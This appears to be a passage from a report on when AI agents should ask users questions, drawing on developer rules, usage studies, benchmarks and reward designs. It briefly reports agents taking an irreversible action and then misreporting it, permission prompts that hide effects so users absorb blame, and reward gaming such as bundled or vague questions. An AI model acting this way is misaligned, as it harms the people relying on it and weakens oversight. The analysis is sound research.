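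Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a game about investment projects to test whether people are glad to hand over decisions, as they would be if deciding were only a burden. One player could keep the right to choose the project and how much effort to put into it, or pass that right to a second player. Effort cost money but made success more likely. The first player stated the minimum effort the second player would have to make before they would hand over the decision. At that level of effort, keeping the decision and handing it over were equally attractive to the first player.

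Keeping the decision and handing it over each amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes. Later in the session, the researchers showed the first player both gambles without mentioning the game, and measured how much money each gamble was worth to that player. If the right to decide had no value of its own, the two gambles should have been worth the same. On average, the gamble from handing over the decision was worth 16.7% more, so a player who could get a gamble worth 100 by keeping control would have given up control only for one worth about 117. The premium grew as the stakes rose, so people weren't just paying a small fixed sum for the fun of playing.

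The players in this game didn't have to justify their choices to a manager or a grieving family, which may be why they were so keen to keep them. A traveller may also want the power to overrule the agent without being asked about every fare. The agent can do both by booking the usual flight, saying what it did and why, and leaving time to change it. The students who heard the doctors' reasoning but didn't have to choose were the least distressed, which is modest evidence for this approach. But it won't help the employee with the Monday flight if her manager can see that she was told about Sunday and did nothing.

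### The nearest human

Responsibility can also fall on someone who had hardly any control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

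One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling water, and much of the early blame fell on them. A permission prompt that shows a command but not its effects can mislead in the same way.

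In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made a mistake, people put more blame on that one, but when both had, people blamed the machine less. When an agent proposes a harmful command and a person approves it, both have made a mistake, so the same pattern would shift blame towards the person. But approving a prompt is less active than driving, and observers might judge it more leniently.

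*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the companies behind AI agents leave nearly all the work of oversight to users. Guidelines and on-screen messages tell people to review claims and double-check for mistakes, but the tools for doing so are "virtually absent". To judge a prompt properly, users have to know the task as an expert would, remember what the agent has already done, follow its plan, and foresee what could go wrong, all while trying to get their own work done.

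The paper also argues that oversight becomes harder the longer someone does it. It draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's point, in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), that the more a machine does, the less its operator practises the skills needed to step in when it fails. A programmer who has approved an agent's code for a year may have become worse at spotting its errors. If developers then treat the approvals as a sign of good work, training may favour plans that are easy to skim, which will give the programmer even less information to judge by.

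This is a position paper that assembles other people's findings, and some of its evidence is thin, such as users' accounts of losing concentration. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on oversight either uses artificial tasks or is largely conceptual. The long-term loss of skill is therefore plausible but not well measured in people who supervise agents. The claim that users get too little information is better supported, since anyone can check what a prompt displays.

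Mitchell and colleagues propose that agents make people think before they approve. For example, a person might record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They also propose grouping related actions for review and barring anyone who gains from an approval from giving it. Some of these measures should improve people's judgment, but they also make the decision more fully the person's own. If the agent still withholds important information, an employee who has typed out a reason for approving will be easier to blame than one who only clicked "yes".

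### When an answer transfers responsibility

A person's answer can make them responsible for a choice if they understood the question, had time to consider it, had a real alternative, and knew everything relevant that the AI knew. Medical ethics sets similar conditions for a patient's consent. Each condition rules out a different case in which holding the person responsible would be unfair. Someone who misread a technical term didn't agree to what it meant. Someone who had five seconds to answer may have understood the words without being able to weigh them. If refusing would have cost them a whole day's work, their "yes" shows little about what they wanted. And if the AI had read that a hotel was closing but didn't say so, the traveller who chose it lacked a fact they needed to make the choice.

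The table applies the conditions to two questions. The first is "The refundable fare costs 90 more, take it?" The second is a prompt that reads only "Run python3 setup.py?", from an agent that has already opened the script.

| Condition | Refundable fare | One-line prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the question | Probably, since it concerns money and a familiar product | Perhaps the command, but not its effects |
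| Had time | Yes, unless the fare is about to expire | Formally yes, but the work stops until they answer |
| Had a real alternative | Yes, the cheaper fare | Only to refuse, which may end the task |
| Knew what the AI knew | Only if the agent passed on the fare rules | No, the agent has read the script and the person hasn't |

The fare question comes close to passing. If the traveller knows that the cheap ticket can't be changed, says "no", and then has to move the meeting, the loss is mostly theirs. The loss isn't theirs if the agent had seen an email about moving the meeting and didn't mention it. The agent could have fixed the question by adding one sentence: "The cheap ticket can't be changed, and Thursday's meeting may move."

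The one-line prompt fails at least one condition and probably three. A programmer who taps "yes" has allowed the agent to run a script, but hasn't accepted the loss of every file the script might delete. A better prompt would read, "This script will delete the 214 files in the folder 'old-reports', and there is no backup. Delete them, move them to the bin, or stop?" A programmer who chose to delete them would then be accepting the loss of those files.

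The first condition needs a qualification, or people could avoid responsibility by not reading. Someone who carelessly ignores a clear warning about deleted files still had a fair chance to understand it. But a fair chance also depends on how many prompts the person has seen, which the developer usually decides. Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command much less often after 50 or more prompts, so a company that asks too many questions can't rely on people having read each one.

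A valid answer also covers only what the person was entitled to decide. A traveller can accept a risk to their own 90, but a programmer isn't entitled to risk leaking customers' data. The programmer may be to blame for approving the command, and the company that built the agent may be to blame for letting it propose one so dangerous. Blaming one doesn't have to reduce the other's blame, so a valid "yes" can make the person responsible without clearing the company.

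### After a yes

The agent must still do only what the person agreed to. If the traveller accepts the refundable fare at 90 extra and the price rises to 140 before the agent pays, the earlier "yes" doesn't cover the difference. The agent should also ask again if it learns something that might have changed the answer, for example that the refund comes only as a voucher. The traveller would want this extra interruption.

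The person who approved an action also isn't responsible for how well the agent carries it out. If the agent books the right fare in the wrong name, the company behind the agent is responsible for the error, whatever the traveller approved. The agent should report the mistake without waiting for the traveller to find it at the airport, and the company should pay to fix it.

Someone may later have to work out who was at fault, so the agent should record the full question along with the reply. A log entry such as "approved by user, 14:02" shows who pressed the button, but to judge whether the approval was fair, a manager would also need to see what was on the screen, what information the agent had but left out, and how many other questions the person had answered that afternoon.

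## When do today's AI systems ask, and what are they told to do?

An employee who books trips through an agent has little say in when it asks questions. The developer decides much of that in training. OpenAI has published a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution for Claude, each describing the behaviour the company wants.

### What the developers want

In the 27 October 2025 edition of its rules, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, the same trade-off as in the value-of-information formula. The assistant should first look for the missing detail in the user's files or on the web. If it can't find it, it should usually attempt the task and say what it assumed, unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too vague.

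| Request | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| Help with a Valentine's card to a husband | Ask about the tone and any shared memories |
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may mean another one |
| The roster of the Giants | Ask which team, unless earlier conversations show which one the user follows |
| A developer's instruction to translate code and output only code | Translate it without asking |

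The Rochester and Giants requests look equally ambiguous, and OpenAI doesn't explain why only one of them calls for a question. Perhaps most people who ask about colleges in Rochester mean the one in New York, whereas three well-known teams are called the Giants, so a guess about the team is more likely to be wrong. In the last case, the code may go straight to a developer's program, so there may be nobody to answer a question.

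For long tasks, OpenAI wanted the assistant and the user to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the assistant may do, what it may spend, and when it must pause. In one example, a user tells the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. The assistant replies with one message that lists its plan, including non-stop flights, three nights near Canary Wharf, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether to go ahead. The question comes just after the user gives the instruction, when it interrupts least, and the user can correct any part of the plan in one reply. Every scope has a time limit, after which the assistant must stop until the user confirms a new one. OpenAI warned against scopes so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, because they might get into the habit of confirming everything.

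Two of the rules can conflict when an action is irreversible. If an action is logically necessary to carry out a request, the assistant should say what it will do but needn't wait for approval. It should also minimise effects that it can't undo. If a user asks it to delete six months of promotional emails, the first rule would let it go ahead. In OpenAI's preferred response, the assistant instead offers to archive the emails, and to show the user a list of newsletters before it unsubscribes from them. When it asks for confirmation of a sensitive or irreversible action, it should state what information it will send, who will receive it, and whether anything about the recipient or the request looks suspicious. This information brings the user much closer to knowing what the AI knows, which is one of the conditions for holding them responsible for a "yes".

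OpenAI issued the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new edition similar in practice to the previous one. The model, which OpenAI now calls GPT, should still ask for clarification when needed.

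OpenAI also wants its model to check with users when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection, such as a request to send an angry email they may later regret. Here the instruction is clear, and the doubt is about whether the user will stand by it. Asking could easily change the user's decision. "Are you sure you want to send this?" may prompt useful second thoughts, or it may talk someone out of a complaint they were right to make. As a safeguard, OpenAI says the model may help the user reflect but must not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as if they had already made it.

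OpenAI also made confirmations easier to switch off by moving the section on side effects from the "root" level, which nobody can override in a conversation, to the "user" level, which users can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports the view that it makes little difference, given what users could already authorise. He mainly criticises the new examples, many of which have obvious answers and so don't show the model what to do in difficult cases.

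Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, it should consider the time lost waiting for a person and look for ways to ask its question and keep working while it waits. It should be most careful just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

The two companies therefore agree on most of the substance but differ in how much they specify. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October edition may have widened the gap. A fixed scope is easier to enforce, since software can stop an agent that reaches its budget or time limit. But no list of limits can anticipate every problem, and an agent that finds the hotel full may need to judge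 whether the traveller would rather hear about it tonight or find in the morning that it has booked a room elsewhere.

### When Claude Code stops to ask

Published rules are only evidence of what a company is aiming for. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition of its rules that its models didn't yet fully follow them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines what Claude Code did in about 500,000 interactive sessions with real users.

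Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than their interruptions as tasks became harder. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, and says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

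One would hope that Claude asks more questions on complex tasks, but it may do so because those tasks involve more decisions. If the hardest tasks had four times as many decisions as the simplest and drew twice as many questions, Claude would be asking half as often per decision. Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Product features, such as a mode in which Claude plans before it acts, may also affect how often it asks.

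From a separate sample of 500,000 completed turns, Anthropic identified the most common reasons why Claude stopped.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between proposed approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

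Only about one stop in eight was a clarifying question in the obvious sense. About a third were requests for something Claude lacked and the person could supply, such as a test result or a password. These requests can be tiresome, but they can hardly create a preference. The largest group, in which Claude offered a choice between approaches, may be more of a problem. A programmer asked to choose between two ways of storing data may have had no view until Claude described them, and Claude decides which options to list and how to describe them. Choosing also makes the programmer partly responsible for a design they may barely understand.

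People's reasons for interrupting Claude hint at questions it failed to ask. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrections. In some of these cases, Claude had probably guessed when it would have been better to ask. In others, it may have made a mistake that no question would have prevented. The study doesn't separate the two. Claude also sorted both sets of reasons itself, and Anthropic's staff had only a limited way to check the sorting because they couldn't read the conversations, to protect users' privacy.

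Anthropic's study also examined nearly a million actions taken by agents that other companies had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked only before irreversible actions would therefore ask about once in every 125 actions, on average. The rate would vary a lot between agents, and one whose whole job is to email customers would still be asking constantly.

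Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It cites changes in how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. This suggests that they are still watching, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous command in time, and they may interrupt more because they give Claude harder work. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so it benefits if customers and regulators accept fewer approval prompts.

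### Too few questions and too many

Researchers can use benchmarks to see which questions were needed, because they decide what information is missing. Usage data can't show this, since nobody knows how each task would have gone without the questions. Most benchmarks have found that models ask too few questions. In ClarifyMT-Bench, which uses multi-turn conversations, language models tended to answer before they had settled what the user meant. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* removed a detail from every task, and even the model that asked most did so in only about half its sessions.

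Tests in which every task lacks something can't detect over-asking, because an agent that always asks will get a perfect score. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, avoided this by writing tasks in pairs. In one version of each task, the agent has everything it needs and should act. In the other, the researchers changed one thing so that the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. They might remove a necessary detail, make two instructions conflict, or have a tool fail partway through. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly.

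An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero. An agent that acts with probability p, regardless of the task, gets both versions right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%.

These scores are less bad than they look. An agent that got 77% of the individual tasks right, with independent errors, would get both tasks right in only about 59% of the pairs (0.77² ≈ 0.59). The test also counts a refusal and a good question as equally correct, so it is a better measure of whether agents stop when they should than of whether they ask good questions. It dates from May 2026, and developers have since released stronger models. But Liu and colleagues found that the ability to hold back was largely independent of the ability to complete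 tasks, so stronger models won't necessarily have improved at it.

The most worrying failure was to act first and object afterwards. In one case, a user asked an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancelled the flight, then found no suitable replacement and told the user that the rebooking had failed. Anyone who read only its last message might think it had been cautious. The researchers caught such cases by checking the record of the agent's actions as well as its messages. The agent could have avoided the problem without asking anything, by looking for a seat before it cancelled.

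There is less evidence of over-asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested certainty-seeking agents that over-asked by design, so their results don't show how often commercial assistants ask needlessly. The "should act" half of each pair in *AGENTABSTAIN* is a fairer test, though an agent can also fail it through incompetence.

The same model can easily ask needless questions and fail to ask necessary ones. Suppose an agent handles 100 bookings, of which 20 need a question. It asks a question in 20 bookings, but only 8 of them needed one. It has asked 12 needless questions and missed 12 necessary ones, even though it asked the right number overall. If the developer trains it to ask twice as often without improving its judgment, so that two questions in five are still needed, it will miss only 4 necessary questions but ask 24 needless ones.

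| | Questions asked | Needed and asked | Needless | Needed but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| After | 40 | 16 | 24 | 4 |

The developer has reduced one error by increasing the other. To reduce both, the agent has to get better at telling which bookings need a question.

It may be bad at this partly because some gaps are easier to notice than others. "Book me a seat" obviously leaves open the choice between window and aisle. But if the agent has assumed that the traveller is flying from the same airport as last time, it won't notice that the request doesn't name one. It may then ask about the seat and guess the airport, although the airport matters far more.

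An AI can reduce the need for questions by stating its assumptions, which lets the user correct any that are wrong and ignore the rest. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, could show its plan at the start of a response so that users could redirect it while it worked. This spares users a question, but only those who read the plan can catch a mistake in it.

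### "Would you like me to…?"

Chatbots often end an answer by offering more help. A traveller who asks about the baggage allowance may get the answer followed by "Would you like a packing list?" This offer may be useful, or it may only prolong the conversation.

In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI wanted the assistant to ask relevant questions that help it serve the user's interests, "not merely to keep the conversation going". When a user mentions a pizza-making party, the assistant may ask whether they are making the pizzas from scratch. It shouldn't ask what kind of pizza they like, because that ignores what they have just said. After "thank you", it may ask whether they need anything else, but after "talk to you later" it should just say goodbye. These examples rule out careless questions, but many of the preferred responses elsewhere in the document still end with a question. In one, the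 assistant explains encryption and then asks whether the user has ever inspected network traffic.

These rules were part of OpenAI's style guidance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the October 2026 edition dropped most such rules, so the line about prolonging conversations may have been removed too.

On 16 March 2026, OpenAI also updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing" at the end of answers, such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". A teaser is worse than an ordinary offer because the user has to send another message to get information that would have fit in the same space. For example, a chatbot that ends with "I can tell you the three mistakes most travellers make" could have named the mistakes instead.

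Nine days later, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) said the company aims to benefit users, rather than to raise revenue or keep them on the site when that does them no good. The update fits this aim, but it also shows that the phrasing had become common enough to need correcting. This may have happened without anyone intending to prolong conversations. If raters prefer answers that end with a friendly offer, training on their ratings would produce more of them.

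OpenAI's note on the update gives no figures for how it affected the length of conversations, and length alone wouldn't show whether the offers help users. Suppose a chatbot adds an offer to 1,000 answers and each offer takes two seconds to read, so users spend about 33 minutes reading them in total. If 50 people accept and each saves a minute they would have spent looking something up, users save 50 minutes and the offers are worthwhile. If only 25 of the 50 get anything useful, users save 25 minutes, which is less than they spent reading the offers. The company would record the same 50 extra exchanges in both cases.

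A company could learn more by leaving the offers off a random sample of answers. If people who didn't see an offer often asked for the same help anyway, the offers probably met a real need. If they left and were just as satisfied the next day, the offers were probably only prolonging conversations.

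## How can a model be trained to ask well?

Developers often train AI agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts the same task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored best. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the score leaves out the time people spend answering the agent's questions. So if the agent completes 80% of bookings when it asks the traveller one question and 82% when it asks ten, training will favour asking ten. For the same reason, the agent may learn to ask for details it could have looked up.

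Value-of-information methods subtract a penalty for each question while the agent is running, and need no training. To train a model to limit its questions in the same way, a developer has to include the penalty in the training score.

### A reward for easy questions

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), Sun, Zhou and colleagues trained agents to ask users questions while finding the parts of a program that need repair or searching web pages to answer research questions. They started with precise requests and had a language model make them vague, which cut the average coding request from 194 words to 11. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, played the user. It could see the precise request, so the agent could ask it for the missing details. It then sorted each question by the effort it took to answer.

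| Effort | What the agent asked for | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Something in the precise request | +0.05 for the session if every question is like this |
| Medium | Something the user doesn't know, so they think about it and say so | −0.1 for each question |
| High | Something the user would have to work to find out, for example by reading the code | −0.5 for each question |

The full reward also includes a task score from 0 to 1 and a term for following what the user says they prefer, such as short questions.

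Preferences aside, suppose two sessions both complete the task. In one, the agent asks two easy questions and gets a reward of 1 + 0.05 = 1.05. In the other, it asks one easy question, one the user can't answer, and one that requires the user to read code. It loses the 0.05 bonus and gets 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4, so training favours the first session.

The training formula weakens these incentives by lowering rewards above 1 to 1 and raising rewards below 0 to 0 before it compares a session with others on the same task. The 1.05 therefore counts as 1, as it would have without the bonus. If the agent had asked the same three questions and failed the task, its −0.6 would have counted as 0, the same as for an agent that failed without bothering anyone. The number of easy questions also makes no difference, because the bonus is 0.05 whether the agent asks one or ten.

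Even so, the effort reward worked well in simulation. The table shows the results for vague coding requests. The last column, which the researchers call proactivity, is the percentage of sessions that required only low effort from the user. A session counts as high effort if the agent gives a wrong answer without asking anything, because the user then has to find and fix the mistake.

| What the reward included | Task score | Low-effort sessions |
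|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 38.6 | 43.7% |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 42.5% |
| Task success and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% |
| Task success and effort | 55.5 | 87.2% |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6% |

Reducing the user's effort barely lowered task performance. Judged by the share of low-effort sessions, training on success alone did little direct harm, and on the research tasks it raised that share slightly, from 37.6% to 39.6%. The full reward raised it to 47.7%. The trained agent also learned when to ask. It asked something in every session with a vague coding request, up from half before training, but still seldom asked when the request was precise.

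The penalties may have stopped the agent from asking some worthwhile questions. In a preliminary experiment without penalties or the bonus, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session, of which the researchers counted 2.39 as good. With penalties alone, it asked 0.81 questions, of which 0.72 were good. Adding the bonus raised the number of good questions to only 1.02. Sun and colleagues don't report whether the lost questions would have improved the work.

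### The test with programmers

The researchers then recruited 33 people with programming experience to repair software with an AI agent. They used 100 tasks and three models, for 300 sessions in total, and didn't tell participants which model they were using.

| | Before training | After training | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 3.45 | 3.75 | 3.79 |
| Problems resolved | 70% | 71% | 85% |

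The trained model resolved barely more problems than before training, so its higher rating probably came from how it dealt with people. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other models, and participants called the amount "about right" 79% of the time.

But it also asked more high-effort questions than the other two models, although the training had penalized these most. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated user's estimates of effort, which differed from the effort real people felt. Some participants complained that it asked generic questions or too many questions, and that it repeated itself when they couldn't supply a detail.

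The conditions also made questions less of a burden than they would be in ordinary work. Participants could see the full problem description and the correct repair, so they could look up many answers on the screen. They were paid about $30 an hour, and the agent wasn't interrupting anything else. The study is good evidence that people prefer an agent that asks to one that guesses, but it provides little evidence of how they would feel if the questions arrived while they were writing a report.

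### Rewarding what the answer adds

A question can be easy to answer and still be useless. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, score a question by how much the reply helps. Their method, CIGAsk, uses a copy of the model that training leaves unchanged. The copy estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply and once with the reply deleted:

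gain = log P(correct answer | with reply) − log P(correct answer | without reply)

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. The reward is 0.3 times this, or about 0.42. In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", but the accounts list figures for two years. When an untrained model asked for more context, the user rephrased the request and the model answered wrongly. The trained model asked "Which period are you asking about?" and answered with the right figure.

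This gain can't teach the model when to ask, because a conversation without a question has no reply to score. Li and colleagues therefore add a second term based on labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one.

On a test about financial tables, the larger of the two models asked about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. This was much better than a prompted model, which asked about clear requests more often than ambiguous ones. But only about 16% of the requests in the test are ambiguous. In 1,000 requests, the larger model would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. Without the second term, it asked about only 4% of the clear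 requests, but it also asked about just 17% of the ambiguous ones.

The gain also differs from the value of information, because a reply that raises the probability of the right answer from 70% to 99% earns a reward of about 0.1 even if the model would have given that answer without it.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* that this kind of reward can fail when the simulated user is too helpful. If the user reveals everything in reply to "can you tell me more?", the model earns a high score for a vague question. They used a strict simulated user that gave details only when the question was specific and relevant. They tested the method on τ-bench, where agents deal with simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Training cut the number of questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task and raised the success rate from 14.9%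 to 17.8%. When they instead rewarded questions that another language model rated highly, the success rate fell to 13.2%. The differences are small, but they suggest that rewarding questions for sounding good can make a model worse at its task.

### Checking questions against a list

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, remove details from questions in subjects such as medicine and mathematics, and keep a list of what is missing. For example, a 65-year-old man with diabetes and acute chest pain becomes "a patient" with chest pain. A second model plays the user and checks each message against the list. Before the last turn, the scores are:

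| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Answers too early | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them in one message | 1.0 |

On the last turn, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and another question −2.

On AskBench, the test that accompanies this method, accuracy on requests with missing details rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. The share of conversations with a redundant question also rose, but only from 0.3% to 3.0%. On a separate test that included some clear requests, the trained model answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, down from 100%. The reported percentages suggest that there were only eight of these, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Some drop is to be expected, though, because the training used requests with something missing and penalized early answers as heavily as any other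 mistake.

### Telling the model what a question costs

The rewards so far build one view of when to ask into the model. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, state the cost in the prompt instead, and train the model to adjust to it. Faced with an ambiguous request, the model can guess, give several answers, or ask a question. Its reward is

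accuracy − α · (number of questions) − β · (number of words in the answer)

On an accuracy scale of 0 to 100, a question that would raise expected accuracy by 10 points is worth asking when α is 2 but not when α is 20. During training, the researchers varied both costs between conversations. The table shows how often the trained models asked a question on a test of ambiguous and clear factual requests.

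| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on stated costs | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted only | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted only | 34% | 30% | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the cost of a question rose, so a developer can't assume that a model will take a cost into account just because the prompt mentions it. The trained model asked less as the cost rose, including at costs that weren't used in training.

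A developer could set α from an estimate of how busy the traveller is. Berant and colleagues leave it to future work to infer α from people's preferences or feedback. They also allowed only one question per conversation, so the model never had to decide whether to ask another.

### Learning from real conversations

*Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Alibaba researchers, replaces simulated users with 2,000 recorded conversations between pharmacists and people who wanted medicine. At each point in a conversation, a language model read the rest of it and listed what the pharmacist went on to find out. The model in training then wrote its own next question. It scored 1 for asking directly about something on the list, 0.5 for a closely related question and 0 for an irrelevant one. It also had to decide whether to continue or stop, and it got no reward if it decided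 wrongly.

A model could exploit this by asking about fever, cough, allergies and sleep in one message in case one matched. The researchers call this the "shotgun effect". To prevent it, they add 1 to the reward for a message with exactly one question, 0.5 for two, and nothing for more. AskBench does the opposite and gives the best score to a message that covers everything. Neither reward depends on how the person reacts, and either could be right. Someone in a meeting may prefer one message with four questions to four interruptions, while someone who is ill and typing on a phone may answer only the first of the four.

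The smaller of two trained models asked a precisely targeted question 41% of the time, up from 13%, and recognized when to stop in 93% of cases, up from 16%. Real records therefore seem good for teaching a model when to stop, perhaps because pharmacists already know roughly how many questions a customer will tolerate. The conversations typically lasted only three to five turns.

Wei and colleagues recommend leaving out details that professionals ask almost everyone about, such as pregnancy, because a model could earn rewards by asking about them every time. This safeguard could also remove necessary questions, such as the one about allergies that a pharmacist asks everyone. The researchers suggest that future versions could penalize a conversation that ends without such a safety question.

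Alibaba put a model trained this way into a medication service with thousands of daily users. Its conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as those of a service run by people. The comparison used the human service's past records, so other differences between the two services could explain some of the gap. A higher purchase rate also doesn't show that patients got what they needed. Sales weren't part of the training reward, and including them could train the model to ask leading questions.

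### What simulated users leave out

All of these approaches except the pharmacy method depend on a simulated user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. As a simulated user, GPT-4o wrote short messages 1% of the time, compared with 29% for people, and was polite about three times as often. Simulated users tended to give every detail at once and rarely lost patience. GPT-5.1 also rated the conversations more generously than people did, especially on whether it would use the agent again. The people were only playing customers, so someone whose flight had really been cancelled might be even less patient.

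Other differences don't show up within a single conversation. A simulated user begins every session fresh and answers the fiftieth question as carefully as the first. It has no work to return to and doesn't come to resent an agent that keeps asking. Its answer is usually fixed in advance, so a question can't change what it wants. This keeps the agent from benefiting by steering the answer, but it also means that asking "do you still want to go?" never makes the user reconsider a trip. The simulated user also faces no consequences for approving the wrong fare, such as missing a meeting or having to explain the expense to a manager.

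A designer could build some of this into the simulated user. For instance, the user could answer correctly 100% of the time at first and 80% of the time after ten questions. The agent would then have a reason to ration its questions, but it would be learning the designer's guess about how quickly people tire. Making simulated users more realistic is also hard. When Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a more lifelike prompt for GPT-5-mini, some of its behaviour moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

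Training the simulated user on real people's chat messages may work better than using an ordinary role-playing model. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained otherwise identical assistants with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained assistant 51% of the time, no better than chance. The figure was 58% for the assistant whose simulated user had learned from real messages.

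This doesn't settle which method is best. In the τ-bench comparison, models specially trained to imitate users resembled people less than many general models did, apparently because they followed the complicated instructions for each role poorly. The effort reward also improved people's ratings even though it used a role-playing model. Chat records contain what people typed, not how the questions affected them, so someone who gave up in irritation may look the same as someone who got what they needed and left.

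### Which costs the rewards count

Of the five costs of asking, these rewards count only interruption, and they count only part of it.

| Cost | What the rewards count | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | The effort of answering, a charge per question, or a penalty for a needless one | Time, errors and stress in the person's other work |
| Attention for later questions | Nothing directly, though a charge per question limits the total | The decline in care from one question to the next |
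| Disclosure | Nothing | What the question reveals, and to whom |
| Changed preferences | Nothing | Whether the question influenced the answer |
| Responsibility | Nothing | Who has to answer for the choice |

The preference term in Sun and colleagues' reward comes closest to accounting for annoyance. Some simulated users want no questions at all, and the agent loses 1 point if it asks them anything, which is as much as it can earn from the task. But the researchers assigned that dislike in advance, and it doesn't grow if the agent keeps asking.

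Disclosure would be the easiest missing cost to add. A developer could mark the private facts in a simulated traveller's file and subtract points whenever a message to a hotel includes one the hotel doesn't need. For responsibility, the developer could check whether a permission prompt leaves out something important that the agent has already read. Changed preferences are much harder to score, because the developer would need to know what the person would have wanted if the agent had asked differently or not at all. A simulated user can't provide that information unless someone has first measured it in real people.

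## How should an AI's questions be rationed?

Penalties in training shape how readily an agent asks questions, but a developer can also control its questions while it runs. An interruption budget limits how many optional questions the agent may ask in one task. A value threshold allows any number of questions, as long as the agent expects each answer to be worth more than a set amount. The developer can also tell the agent in its prompt to ask sparingly.

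*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) compared all three controls on 382 customer-service tasks from a shop's support desk, an airline, a phone company and an online store. Eight language models attempted each task three times. Another model played the customer, who opened with a vague request such as "Find me milks & creams" and gave details only when asked.

### The cost of a good question and a poor one

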